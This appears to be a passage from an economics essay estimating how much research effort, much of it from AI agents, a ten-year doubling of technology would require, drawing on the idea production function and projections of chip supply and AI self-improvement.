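If inventors are as productive as ever, something else must be holding back growth, and Asterisk argues that the problem is markets. It notes that the stock market values the average patent less than it used to, even though breakthroughs have become more common. It also cites Decker and colleagues, who found that productivity within firms had kept growing at its old rate while less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones.

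That second finding supports Asterisk's conclusion less than it seems to, because research effort inside the average company rose a great deal over this period. If companies did much more research and their productivity grew no faster, then research productivity fell within companies, even before accounting for competition for market share.

*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, reads Fort and colleagues more carefully. It points out that firms can still turn ideas into growth. Growth is slowed by trends that affect all firms, whether or not they innovate. Fort and colleagues do not identify these trends, but EIG suggests some candidates. Know-how may spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, slower workforce growth may mean fewer start-ups, and large companies may use political connections to keep out competitors.

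Between the 1980s and the 2000s, research effort rose about 1.7-fold while TFP growth hardly changed. By a rough calculation, growth of 1.25% a year would have risen to about 2.1% if research productivity had stayed constant. To explain the whole gap, a drag of this kind would have to be about 0.9 percentage points a year, which is large but believable.

The explanation fails over the longer period. If research productivity had stayed at its 1930s level, TFP would now be growing about 41 times as fast as it is, or roughly 50% a year. No plausible failure of competition could reduce growth by that much. Fort and colleagues' data begin in the late 1970s, so they do not cover the decades when much of the fall happened.

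Chips are also hard to explain this way, because density is a physical property of the product and chip makers had every reason to use the best designs they had. Weak markets also can't explain the possible signs of a slowdown in basic science, such as Clancy's finding on Nobel prizes, since most basic research never has to be sold.

Another possible explanation, besides scarce ideas and weak markets, is that firms replace one another's innovations sooner. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a study of American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, found that firms' gains from research grew larger but became obsolete sooner. A company might spend heavily on a better product, only for a rival to overtake it two years later. Each firm's research is then productive, but much of it replaces another firm's recent work. Bloom and colleagues raise the related possibility that established firms do more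 "defensive" research to protect their position.

The long decline therefore probably means that progress has become harder, at least in the sense that matters for a ten-year doubling. This is much less clear for the period since about 1980, when weaker competition, faster obsolescence and less able researchers could together explain a good part of the measured fall. Bloom and colleagues could accept this with little change to their argument, since they measure how hard growth is to achieve, whatever the cause.

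### What the explanations mean for AI

If useful discoveries are becoming scarcer, AI researchers will face the same problem as human ones, and their number or ability will have to keep rising. Faster progress would also use up the easier discoveries sooner. The 13-year halving time comes from a period of slow growth, so research productivity could fall much faster in a decade when technology doubled.

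A decline in researchers' ability should matter much less with AI researchers. Hiring more people eventually means hiring less able ones, but every copy of an AI model is equally able. In 2009, the economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and working in larger teams, and argued that people have to learn more and more before they can add anything new. This problem may also matter much less with AI, because a model can absorb the knowledge of many specialties in training and its copies do not have to learn it again.

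If the economy is the cause, the effect of AI depends on how the drag on growth works. If the drag takes 0.9 percentage points off growth each year no matter how much research firms do, AI could overcome it by producing more inventions, especially since Fort and colleagues find that patents are still associated with growth in the firms that own them. But if most new inventions replace other recent ones, producing ten times as many could mean that each is replaced much sooner. Laboratories would then look far more productive while the technology level rose only a little faster. Slow adoption would have a similar effect, since a better seed, for example, doesn't raise yields until farmers plant it.

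Better research tools may not be enough to stop the decline. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a short forum post, points out that ideas can get harder to find while people also get better at finding them, and that growth depends on the balance between the two. The measured decline already includes the benefit of every tool researchers adopted during these decades, including computers, the internet and gene sequencing. AI would have to help more than those tools did, or supply far more research effort than people ever have.

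The calculations below use 13 years as the baseline halving time for research productivity, because that estimate rests on the longest record and covers the whole economy. For AI, 17 years is a reasonable alternative, since it removes the estimated effect of declining human ability. A reader who gives more weight to the decades since 1980 could use 26 years.

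## Calculating the research effort a ten-year doubling needs

The 13-year halving time comes from a period of slow growth, so estimating the effort needed for a much faster decade requires a formula that relates the growth of technology to the amount of research and the level of technology already reached. With commonly used values, the formula implies that a ten-year doubling would require about ten times today's research effort immediately and about 90 times today's effort by the end of the first decade.

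### The idea production function

The formula is called the idea production function:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the technology level and S is research effort, as before. The constant α converts research effort into growth. It cancels out whenever we compare one year with another, so we don't need to know its value.

The exponent λ measures the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles growth. A value below 1 means that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. At 0.75, doubling research effort raises growth about 1.7-fold, and a hundredfold increase raises it about 32-fold.

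The exponent β measures the fishing-out effect. If β is zero, past progress does not make further progress harder. If β is 2.4, each doubling of the technology level cuts the growth from a fixed research effort to 19% (2^−2.4) of what it was.

The size of β also helps answer the objection that percentages are an unfair benchmark. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, points out that when β is above 1, improvements of a fixed absolute size also get harder to achieve. His rough estimate of β for the US economy is 3, if λ is 1.

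In a steady state, technology grows at a constant rate. The right-hand side of the formula must then be constant too, so the growth of S^λ has to cancel the decline of A^(−β):

λ × growth of S = β × growth of A

Dividing both sides by β gives the steady-state growth rate:

growth of A = λ × growth of S ÷ β

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, and assumes that research effort grows by 4% a year without AI. Technology then grows by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year, the baseline used here. Even this pace may be hard for people to maintain. Jones attributes only about 20% of US growth since 1950 to population growth. Most of the rest came from better education, better use of talent and resources, and a rising share of people in research, none of which can continue indefinitely.

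### The main example

To double technology in ten years, we need growth of 6.9% a year, about 5.5 times the baseline. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Reach the new pace.** S^0.75 has to rise 5.5-fold, so S has to rise by 5.5^(1/0.75), or about 9.8-fold.
2. **Keep up the pace while technology doubles.** S has to rise by a further 2^(β/λ). This is 2^3.2, or about 9.2-fold, which means growth of 25% a year for ten years.
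3. **Multiply the two.** By the end of the decade, research effort is about 90 times today's level.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that there are roughly ten million working researchers. Based on that estimate, the world would need the equivalent of nearly 100 million researchers at the start of the decade and 900 million at the end. Without AI, 4% annual growth would increase the number to about 15 million by the end of the decade.

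A ten-year doubling needs both the initial jump in research effort and the later growth. If research effort rises 9.8-fold and then stays constant, technology grows by 6.9% a year at first, but the rate falls to 2.6% by the end of the decade, and the technology level rises by only 50% over the ten years. Economists call models in which growth slows in this way semi-endogenous. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) explains that in these models, more research, or more efficient research, raises the level of technology and can speed up growth for a while, but does not change the long-run growth rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. A fixed population of artificial researchers cannot sustain exponential growth, so that population has to keep growing, just as the human one did.

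The steady-state equation gives the 25% a year by which effort has to grow, but it only applies once technology is already growing at the new pace. Effort has to jump first to reach that pace, which people often forget. If effort grew by 25% a year from today's level without the jump, technology would rise by just 27% in the first decade, and the first doubling would take about 19 years.

Research effort is unlikely to jump tenfold overnight, so the table includes other paths. Each path doubles technology in exactly ten years, with the same λ and β.

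| Path of research effort | Effort at start (today = 1) | Effort after ten years | Yearly growth of technology, start to end | Total research, in years of today's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump, then no growth | 35 | 35 | 18% to 3.4% | 350 |
| A jump, then 25% growth a year | 9.8 | 90 | 6.9% throughout | 360 |
| No jump, 72% growth a year | 1 | 230 | 1.25% to 14% | 420 |

All three cases require a similar total amount of research for a single doubling, roughly 350 to 420 years' worth at today's rate, done in ten years. The final level of effort varies much more. The third path, which requires a 230-fold increase, is probably the most realistic if AI adds research effort gradually. It also leaves technology growing at twice the necessary pace when the next doubling begins.

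The starting growth rate also matters somewhat. If technology is now growing at 0.9% a year, the long-run average from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the initial jump is about 15-fold, and effort after ten years is about 140 times today's.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table repeats the three-step calculation with other values of λ and β.

| Case | λ | β | Initial jump | Further increase per doubling | Effort after ten years (today = 1) |
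|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.75 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 90 |
| No duplication | 1 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 8.6 | 48 |
| No duplication, adjusted for less able graduates | 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 31 |
| No duplication, research productivity halving every 26 years | 1 | 2.1 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 24 |
| Heavy duplication | 0.5 | 1.6 | 31 | 9.2 | 280 |
| Very heavy duplication | 0.25 | 0.8 | 950 | 9.2 | 8,700 |

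The β of 3.1 is Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy, as MacAskill and Moorhouse report it. The 2017 version of the study estimated 3.4, which would raise the second row's result from 48 to 59. The third row uses a check from *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019), which adds one percentage point a year to the growth of graduates' wages as a rough correction for the falling ability of the average graduate. This lowers β to 2.5. The third row is for readers who prefer a 17-year halving time, and the fourth is for those who prefer 26 years.

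For the first decade, λ matters most because it alone determines the size of the initial jump, while the ratio of β to λ determines how much effort each doubling adds. Changing β from 2.1 to 3.4 while λ stays at 1 only moves the result from 24 to 59, whereas the rows with heavy duplication run into the hundreds or thousands. From the past record, we can mainly estimate the ratio. Effort grew about 3.2 times as fast as technology in the main example, and many pairs of β and λ fit that ratio equally well, including those in the last two rows of the table.

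λ is also harder to measure. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of the return to extra research effort, which range from about 0.1 to 0.85, with most below 0.5. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods, cites a separate review of many studies that also found fairly strong diminishing returns.

Bloom and colleagues prefer a λ of 1. They argue that dividing research spending by wages already allows for some loss of talent. They also expect less duplication when research expands gradually than when it doubles in a single year. The second argument is reasonable for the twentieth century, but it gives little support for a λ of 1 here, because a ten-year doubling requires research effort to grow several times faster than it ever has across the economy.

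AI could push λ in either direction. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu's finding that about half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect comes from a decline in researchers' average ability. Copies of an AI model would not have that problem, so λ should be closer to 1 for them. But thousands of copies of one model might try the same ideas, unless something coordinates them or makes them think differently from one another. A λ of 0.75 seems a fair middle value, but the evidence does not rule out 0.5, which would triple the research effort required.

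### Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner

In the formula, the fishing-out effect depends on how far technology has advanced, not on how much time has passed. The most common mistake in this kind of estimate is to assume that research productivity will keep falling by about 5% a year however fast technology advances.

With the main values of λ and β, research productivity halves each time technology improves by about 24%. At 1.25% growth, that takes 17 years. At the pace of a ten-year doubling, it takes just over three. (The 13-year figure is shorter than 17 partly because technology grew faster than 1.25% a year over much of the period behind it.)

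The mistake can make the required research effort look about five times too large. Suppose λ is 1 and someone expects research productivity to halve every 13 years even as technology doubles in ten. Productivity would then be at 59% of its current level by the end of the decade, and 5.5-fold growth would take 9.4 times today's effort, whereas the formula gives 48 times.

Computer chips are good evidence that the decline in research productivity follows the pace of progress. Research productivity has fallen by about 7% a year for chips and about 5% for the economy as a whole. It fell faster for chips because companies expanded research so fast and made so much progress. Bloom and colleagues calculate β by dividing the rate of decline by the rate of progress. Chip density grew 35% a year, which gives a β of 0.2, the lowest among the cases of falling research productivity for which they calculate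 it. TFP grew about 1.5% a year, which gives a β of more than 3 for the economy. Each doubling of chip density therefore took only about 15% more research effort, while a doubling of the economy's technology level takes nearly nine times the research effort.

The three-year halving time assumes that fishing-out caused nearly all of the past decline. If part of the decline came from weaker competition or less able researchers, that part would not necessarily speed up when AI makes discoveries faster. A β of 2.1 to 2.5 roughly allows for this. With λ at 1, research productivity would then halve every four to five years, which is still much faster than in the past.

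### The effort needed for a century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contains the best-known calculation of this kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how much research effort it would take to fit a century of progress, at the usual 1.25% a year, into ten years. Technology has to grow ten times as fast as usual, so research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To sustain that pace, effort must then grow by 40% a year instead of the usual 4%. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold.

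They then replace the unrealistic jump with a smooth path and calculate numerically that research effort would have to double about once a year, growing roughly 1,000-fold over the decade. They later raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for physical experiments and equipment.

A ten-year doubling is a much easier target than a century of progress in ten years. At 1.25% a year, a century of progress multiplies the technology level by about 3.5, which is less than twice the increase from a doubling, but it needs far more research effort. With an initial jump, research effort must reach 90 times today's level for the doubling and 620 times for the century of progress. On a smooth path, the figures are 230 and 1,000. The true gap is probably wider, because the method used here gives higher figures for the century of progress than theirs. If growth compounds continuously instead of once a year,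 their path with a jump ends at about 1,200 times today's effort, and their smooth path at about 2,700. The higher figures don't change their conclusion, since they expect AI research effort to grow at least ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort.

### If extra researchers soon stop helping

That margin depends on λ staying at 0.75 however large the research workforce becomes. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less favourable possibility, which they credit to Phil Trammell. A growing population of AI researchers would first do the tasks that are easy to divide among many workers. The remaining tasks would be harder to divide, until almost all of them were experiments that have to happen one after another and adding researchers would help little.

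To represent this, they replace the idea production function with a logarithmic one:

growth rate of A = θ × ln(S)

Here θ is a constant, and ln is the natural logarithm. They choose the units of S so that a small increase in today's effort has the same effect as it would with λ at 0.75. The two formulas therefore diverge only when the change in effort is large. If effort rises ten-million-fold, the original formula raises growth about 178,000-fold before any fishing-out, while the logarithmic formula raises it only 13-fold. Starting from the 1.5% annual growth they use in this footnote, a 13-fold rise gives 19.6%. This is still above their tenfold target, but they concede that the case "no longer seems clear", especially because the new formula leaves out the fishing-out effect.

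Applying the same formula to a ten-year doubling gives an initial jump in research effort of about 430-fold instead of 9.8-fold. This is far smaller than a ten-million-fold increase in supply. A century of progress in a decade would need an initial jump of about 160,000-fold, so the ten-year doubling has a much larger safety margin.

The margin disappears if we include the fishing-out effect again. With β at 2.4, once technology has doubled, the same effort produces less than a fifth as much growth, so ln(S) has to rise more than fivefold to compensate. The effort needed by the end of the first decade is then more than 20 quadrillion (2 × 10^16) times today's. Even MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario, a hundred-trillion-fold increase in AI research effort, would not be enough.

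The logarithmic formula cannot hold for the past, though. With the chosen units, it implies that technology stops growing when research effort is about a quarter of today's level. If effort has grown by 4% a year, it was at that level in the early 1990s, when technology was certainly improving. The formula is more useful as a warning about amounts of research that nobody has tried. The real returns to AI researchers probably lie between the two formulas, and will depend heavily on how much of research is spent waiting for one result before starting the next step.

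### How far the formula can be trusted

Estimates of λ and β are uncertain even without the logarithmic alternative. Erdil and colleagues say Bloom's method gives rough estimates. More sophisticated statistics often don't help, because it is hard to know which research contributed to which improvement. In many of the cases they examined, no measure of research effort predicted progress significantly better than assuming that effort had no effect. They do not conclude that research is useless, because effort and technology both tend to rise steadily, so the data contain few of the sudden changes that would reveal how one affects the other.

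A ten-year doubling would also be well outside the range of the data. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, US research effort rose 23-fold and the technology level doubled about twice. The first AI-driven doubling would therefore be a gain of a size already seen, but it would happen in ten years instead of about forty and with a far larger increase in effort.

The parameters might not stay the same. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) start from the same formula to study AI that speeds up AI research, but they let the returns to effort and to past progress change over time. They warn that accelerating progress may not keep accelerating, because some other input can become scarce. The fishing-out effect could weaken if AI opened up new fields, or strengthen as technologies approached physical limits.

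Errors in β also compound with each doubling. If λ is 1, the first doubling multiplies the necessary effort by 5.7 when β is 2.5 and by 10.6 when it is 3.4, less than a twofold difference. After three doublings, the multiples are about 180 and 1,180. A moderate error in β therefore makes a thirty-year estimate unreliable, though a ten-year estimate remains usable.

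## Estimating how much research effort AI can supply

A ten-year doubling would at first need the work of nearly 100 million researchers. People supply about ten million, so AI would have to do the work of the other 88 million. At the end of 2026 it probably does the work of about 200,000, though the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. But AI's supply is growing several-fold a year, so even a large error in the 2026 estimate moves the date of a doubling by only a few years.

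### From chips to researchers

Most AI research work now comes from agents, which are AI models that work through a task on their own, running programs and looking things up as they go. The number of agents the world can run depends on its stock of AI chips, so we can estimate AI's research effort by multiplying five numbers:

AI research effort = chips × share used for research × agents per chip × 4.2 × value of an agent's hour

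The factor of 4.2 adjusts for working hours, since an agent can run for 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40. The last number compares an hour of an agent's work with an hour of an average researcher's, so it must account for both speed and quality. *Counting AGIs* describes five other ways to do the conversion, including a comparison between chips and the human brain, but a method based on agents that people already run needs fewer assumptions.

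Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, money and software behind AI, has published enough data to estimate the stock of AI chips in two ways. Both estimates use Nvidia's GB300, a leading AI chip, as the unit.

The first estimate starts from a forecast in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. Li and Bye (2026) used projected memory shipments to work out how many AI chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. They calculate that these chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives a benchmark result of 57.5 agents per GB300 chip. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents implies about 33 million chips. If production grows 2.5-fold a year, about 36% of them, or 12 million, will exist by the end of 2026.

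The second estimate starts from the number of chips sold. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Nvidia had sold 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips by the end of 2025, which together have the rated speed of about 2.8 million GB300s. Multiplying by 4.6, the latest yearly growth in the world's capacity to run agents, gives the equivalent of about 13 million GB300s. Older chips add little, because the same benchmark found that an H200, from Nvidia's previous generation, could run only 1.4 agents.

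**Agents per chip.** The benchmark comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, which replays real coding sessions of up to 200 steps and adds agents until the system responds too slowly (*First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). The best models need far more computing power than DeepSeek's. Li and Bye estimate that on the chips projected through 2027, agents using the best models could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, which works out to one to five agents per chip.

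| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (GB300 equivalents) | 8 million | 12 million | 16 million | Projected from sales and shipments |
| Share running research agents | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | Guessed |
| Agents per chip | 1 | 2 | 5 | Measured for DeepSeek's model, estimated for the best ones |
| Full-time workers' hours per agent | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | Arithmetic |
| Value of an agent's hour (researcher = 1) | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Guessed, with some evidence |

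In the central case, 240,000 chips run 480,000 research agents. The agents work as many hours as 2 million full-time workers and do the work of 200,000 researchers, which adds 2% to human research effort. The estimate ranges from about 3,400 researchers with every input at its low value to 17 million with every input at its high value. The errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, and treating them as independent narrows the range to about 20,000 to 2 million researchers.

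**The share used for research** is a guess because nobody publishes it. In their revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that 20% of computing serves paying customers. The central value of 2% comes from assuming that a tenth of that goes to research. AI companies also use a great deal of computing for their own research, but much of it trains models or runs experiments rather than running AI that does a researcher's work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its computing about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development, and that most of its research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments, not to final training runs.

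**The value of an agent's hour** is the hardest input to estimate. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architecture or data analysis, and asks human judges whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later succeeded on 15.8%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newer model. However, these success rates don't measure productivity, and they come from freelance work rather than research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models on the group's own research and office tasks. The six included Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two strongest models on Epoch's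 capability index, but none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

OpenAI's own use of agents provides a check on the guesses. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The central estimate implies about a fifteenth of that, or 0.2 days, per researcher worldwide. This seems reasonable, since few laboratories use agents as heavily as the company that makes them. If every researcher in the world caught up with OpenAI and an agent's hour were still worth a tenth of a researcher's, AI would supply the equivalent of about 3 million researchers, far short of 88 million.

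If all 12 million chips ran research agents, they would supply the hours of about 100 million full-time workers. At the guessed value of an agent's hour today, that would only double the world's research effort. If agents were as good as average researchers, it would raise research effort 11-fold, slightly more than the initial jump needed to double discoveries every ten years.

### How fast the supply is growing

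*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, October 2026) reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Capacity to run agents has grown faster, rising 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li). Agents depend heavily on how fast a chip can move data in and out of its memory, and newer chips have improved at this more than at raw calculation. Some of the gain came from replacing a generation of chips that was poor at running agents, so growth this fast may be hard to repeat every year.

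Software improvements add to this. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Genewein and colleagues put its growth at about threefold a year over the past decade, and cite a more recent estimate of sixfold for modern models. Cunningham and colleagues give a lower figure of about 2.5-fold a year, based on a 700-fold fall in the computing needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2 between 2019, when GPT-2 was released, and 2026.

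Those figures are for training, but the number of researchers AI can supply depends more on the cost of running a finished model. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that this cost also improves about threefold a year. Prices for a given test score have fallen faster, by 5- to 13-fold a year, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more spending and better algorithms together increase "effective" computing about tenfold a year.

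Even the slowest of these rates is far above the 25% a year that research effort must grow once technology is advancing at the new pace. The tenfold increase needed first is harder to achieve, and AI is starting from only 2% of human effort. The next table therefore shows how long technology would take to double from today's level. It uses the main values of λ and β, adds AI's effort to a constant level of human effort, and assumes that AI can do every kind of research.

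| Yearly growth of AI research effort | Starting from 20,000 | Starting from 200,000 | Starting from 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (cheaper chips only) | 27 years | 22 years | 16 years |
| 2.5-fold (growth of chip sales) | 13 years | 11 years | 8 years |
| 4.6-fold (recent growth of agent capacity) | 8.5 years | 7 years | 5.5 years |
| 10-fold (growth of effective computing) | 6 years | 5 years | 4 years |

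On these assumptions, a doubling takes 11 years if AI research effort grows as fast as chip sales, just missing the ten-year target, and seven years if it grows as fast as agent capacity has recently. Most of the progress comes at the end. In the first four years of the 11-year case, AI does less research than people, and technology improves only slightly faster than it does now.

The 11-year case also requires AI research effort to grow about 21,000-fold, which would be very hard to achieve by adding chips alone. Effort would grow about 24,000-fold without any more chips if the share of chips running research agents rose from 2% to 20%, an agent's hour became as valuable as a researcher's, and agents became three times cheaper to run each year for five years. This is too optimistic as a forecast because the gains overlap. Developers can use better software to run more agents or better ones,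 and better agents usually need more computing.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse's projection

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts from a later point, when AI's total research effort matches humanity's. Reaching that point from the central estimate of 200,000 would take about two and a half years if AI's effort grew 4.6-fold a year, or a little over four years if it grew 2.5-fold. After that, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI's effort to grow 5-fold a year in a conservative scenario and 25-fold in an aggressive one.

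Either annual growth rate would quickly meet the requirement. At 5-fold growth, total research effort reaches 9.8 times today's level about 16 months after AI matches people, and 90 times within three years. At 25-fold growth, it reaches those levels after about 8 and 17 months. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI's cognitive work is already growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. They are comparing percentage growth rates. A 25-fold rise is growth of 2,400% a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%.

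The projection rests on trends from before 2025. Computing for the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year, and algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse add another threefold gain from improvements made after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, but this figure is an informal estimate by Anthropic. The training trend is also uncertain, with a 90% range of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year for 2022 to 2024.

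The conservative scenario now looks reasonable for a few years, because agent capacity has been growing nearly that fast even without better models. Sustaining that pace for a decade seems less plausible because it would require a ten-million-fold increase, but a ten-year doubling needs only the first few years of that growth. In the aggressive scenario, software would have to contribute more than a fivefold gain every year on top of the recent growth in agent capacity, which will probably slow.

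### When AI improves AI

Research effort could grow much faster if AI did the research that makes AI better. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen once AI systems could do all the work of human AI researchers. It holds the number of chips fixed to separate the effect of software from that of hardware.

In the simplest version, better software allows the same chips to run more AI researchers, so research effort S rises in proportion to software efficiency, written A here. The idea production function then becomes:

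growth rate of A = α × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, every improvement makes the next one come faster. If β is larger, progress slows down because the difficulty of finding new discoveries rises faster than the number of researchers. In the steady-state equation, λ ÷ β equals the growth of A divided by the growth of S, so Forethought asks whether AI software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. For technology in the whole economy, λ ÷ β is only about 0.3, so research that only fed back into itself would slow down.

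Forethought estimates that AI software efficiency doubles every six months, based on data from several fields. The computing needed to run the best image-recognition systems halved every 15 months between 2012 and 2017. The computing needed to train systems that translate languages or play Go halved every four to six months. Training efficiency for language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, and the cost of running them halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021. Forethought measures research effort by the number of human researchers in the field, and finds that software has probably improved faster than that number has grown. If so, the feedback would be strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating.

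There are good reasons to doubt this result. The six-month figure is a compromise between two imperfect measures. One leaves out improvements made after training, and the other includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. In one analysis of algorithms of all kinds, nearly half of the families examined had barely improved in decades. The measure of effort is a bigger problem. The computing power available to AI researchers for experiments has grown rapidly, and OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If part of the progress came from those experiments, counting only researchers understates how much research effort grew and makes the feedback look too strong.

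Forethought considers whether a fixed number of chips would limit experiments, and whether the months needed to train each new model would slow the cycle. It argues that more efficient algorithms make both experiments and training runs quicker. This is reasonable, but it assumes that experiments that use little compute remain a good guide to what works in the largest models.

Cunningham and colleagues ran a similar test in September 2026 with newer data, measuring AI capability on an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. AI's contribution to its own progress is therefore too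 weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, although they find that it has been getting stronger.

The 9% may already be out of date. OpenAI reports that agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff until June 2026, but three times as many by August. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures that growth at API prices, the rates that outside customers pay. But heavier use does not prove that research has sped up. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than agent use, because its researchers will spend more of their time on tasks that agents do badly, and computing for experiments may run short.

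*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues more confidently that feedback through software alone could compress years of AI progress into months. Its best argument is that a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while better hardware takes longer because it requires factories and data centres. That would make the feedback fast once it was strong enough, but it does not show that the 15% threshold can be reached.

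An acceleration in AI research might also do little for other research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as finding ways to make AI training more efficient, from "broad" ones that are useful across the economy. AI's narrow capabilities could improve very quickly while its broad ones improve slowly. A ten-year doubling needs better crops, drugs and machines, so only broad improvement counts towards it. However, the doubling does not need a self-sustaining acceleration. The 11-year and 7-year results above assume that AI's research effort grows at a constant rate.

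### What superintelligence would add

The calculation so far has assumed that AI agents are at best as good as average researchers. Superintelligent agents would accomplish more per hour. If each hour of their work were worth ten hours of an average researcher's, and every existing chip ran such agents, they would supply the equivalent of a billion researchers. That is more than would be needed to keep discoveries doubling every ten years, even at the end of the first decade. But a superintelligent model would probably need more computing power than today's models, so each chip might run far fewer agents.

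**Speed** matters most when one step has to follow another. If a proof takes a mathematician ten years of continuous thought, ten thousand equally fast copies may not finish it any sooner, but one copy that thinks ten times as fast could finish in a year. But the faster each agent has to run, the fewer agents a system can run at once. Artificial Analysis tests chips with agents that produce 20, 60 or 180 tokens (short pieces of text) per second.

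**Breadth** would reduce the need for large teams of specialists. A system that had mastered every field could find that chemists had already solved a problem holding up battery designers. It could also divide a project among its copies with less overlap, which would bring λ closer to 1. Today's models already have some knowledge of every field, so the extra gain would have to come from using that knowledge more deeply.

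**Better choice of problems** could be worth more than either. If one research project in ten now leads to something useful, and superintelligence raised that to five in ten without making the successes smaller, the same effort would produce five times as much progress. With λ at 0.75, achieving this only by adding researchers would take about 8.6 times as many, which is nearly the whole initial jump. Agents currently contribute least to choosing problems. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write, and people still decide which ideas to pursue.

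However, choosing better problems gives a one-time gain. It raises the constant α in the formula but leaves β unchanged, so effort would still have to grow by 25% a year. To sustain the doublings, superintelligence would have to keep improving, keep growing in number, or open up fields where discoveries are easier to make. Genewein and colleagues caution that even a system far beyond human ability would not be all-powerful, and they do not assume that it could cure ageing or build whatever it could design.

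### Reasons the supply could fall short

The estimate could be too high because running more copies of an AI does not necessarily produce more good ideas. Moderately diminishing returns would not change the timing much. In the heavy-duplication case from the earlier calculation, with λ at 0.5 and β at 1.6, the doubling estimated at 11 years takes about 12.5, and the one estimated at 7 years takes about 8. The delays are short because research effort that grows several-fold a year soon meets even a much larger requirement.

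A hard limit on how far the work can be divided would matter far more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an argument by Philip Trammell, now the organization's head of economics, that such a limit could delay or even prevent runaway technological growth. The logarithmic formula in the last section is based on an objection he raised. Under that formula with fishing-out, AI would need about 45 years of 2.5-fold annual growth to supply the effort that the first doubling requires.

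Research also has to compete for chips. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand seemed to be growing about tenfold. If that continues, the best models will become more expensive to use. A company that can sell an agent's time to a bank or a film studio has no reason to sell it to a university that pays less. But research has room to grow from a share as small as 2%, and AI companies have a motive to put agents on their own research first.

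Matching the work of 88 million researchers with AI would be prohibitively expensive at today's prices. Li and Bye estimate that a fifth of the projected hardware could earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Dividing that by the hours of work it would supply gives $19,000 to $190,000 a year for the hours of one full-time worker. If an agent's hour is worth a tenth of a researcher's, matching the 88 million would cost $16 trillion to $170 trillion a year. The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on all its research. But Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold a year. If prices fell as quickly, the bill after three years would be $250 billion to $2.6 trillion a year, which governments and companies could conceivably pay for a doubling of technology.

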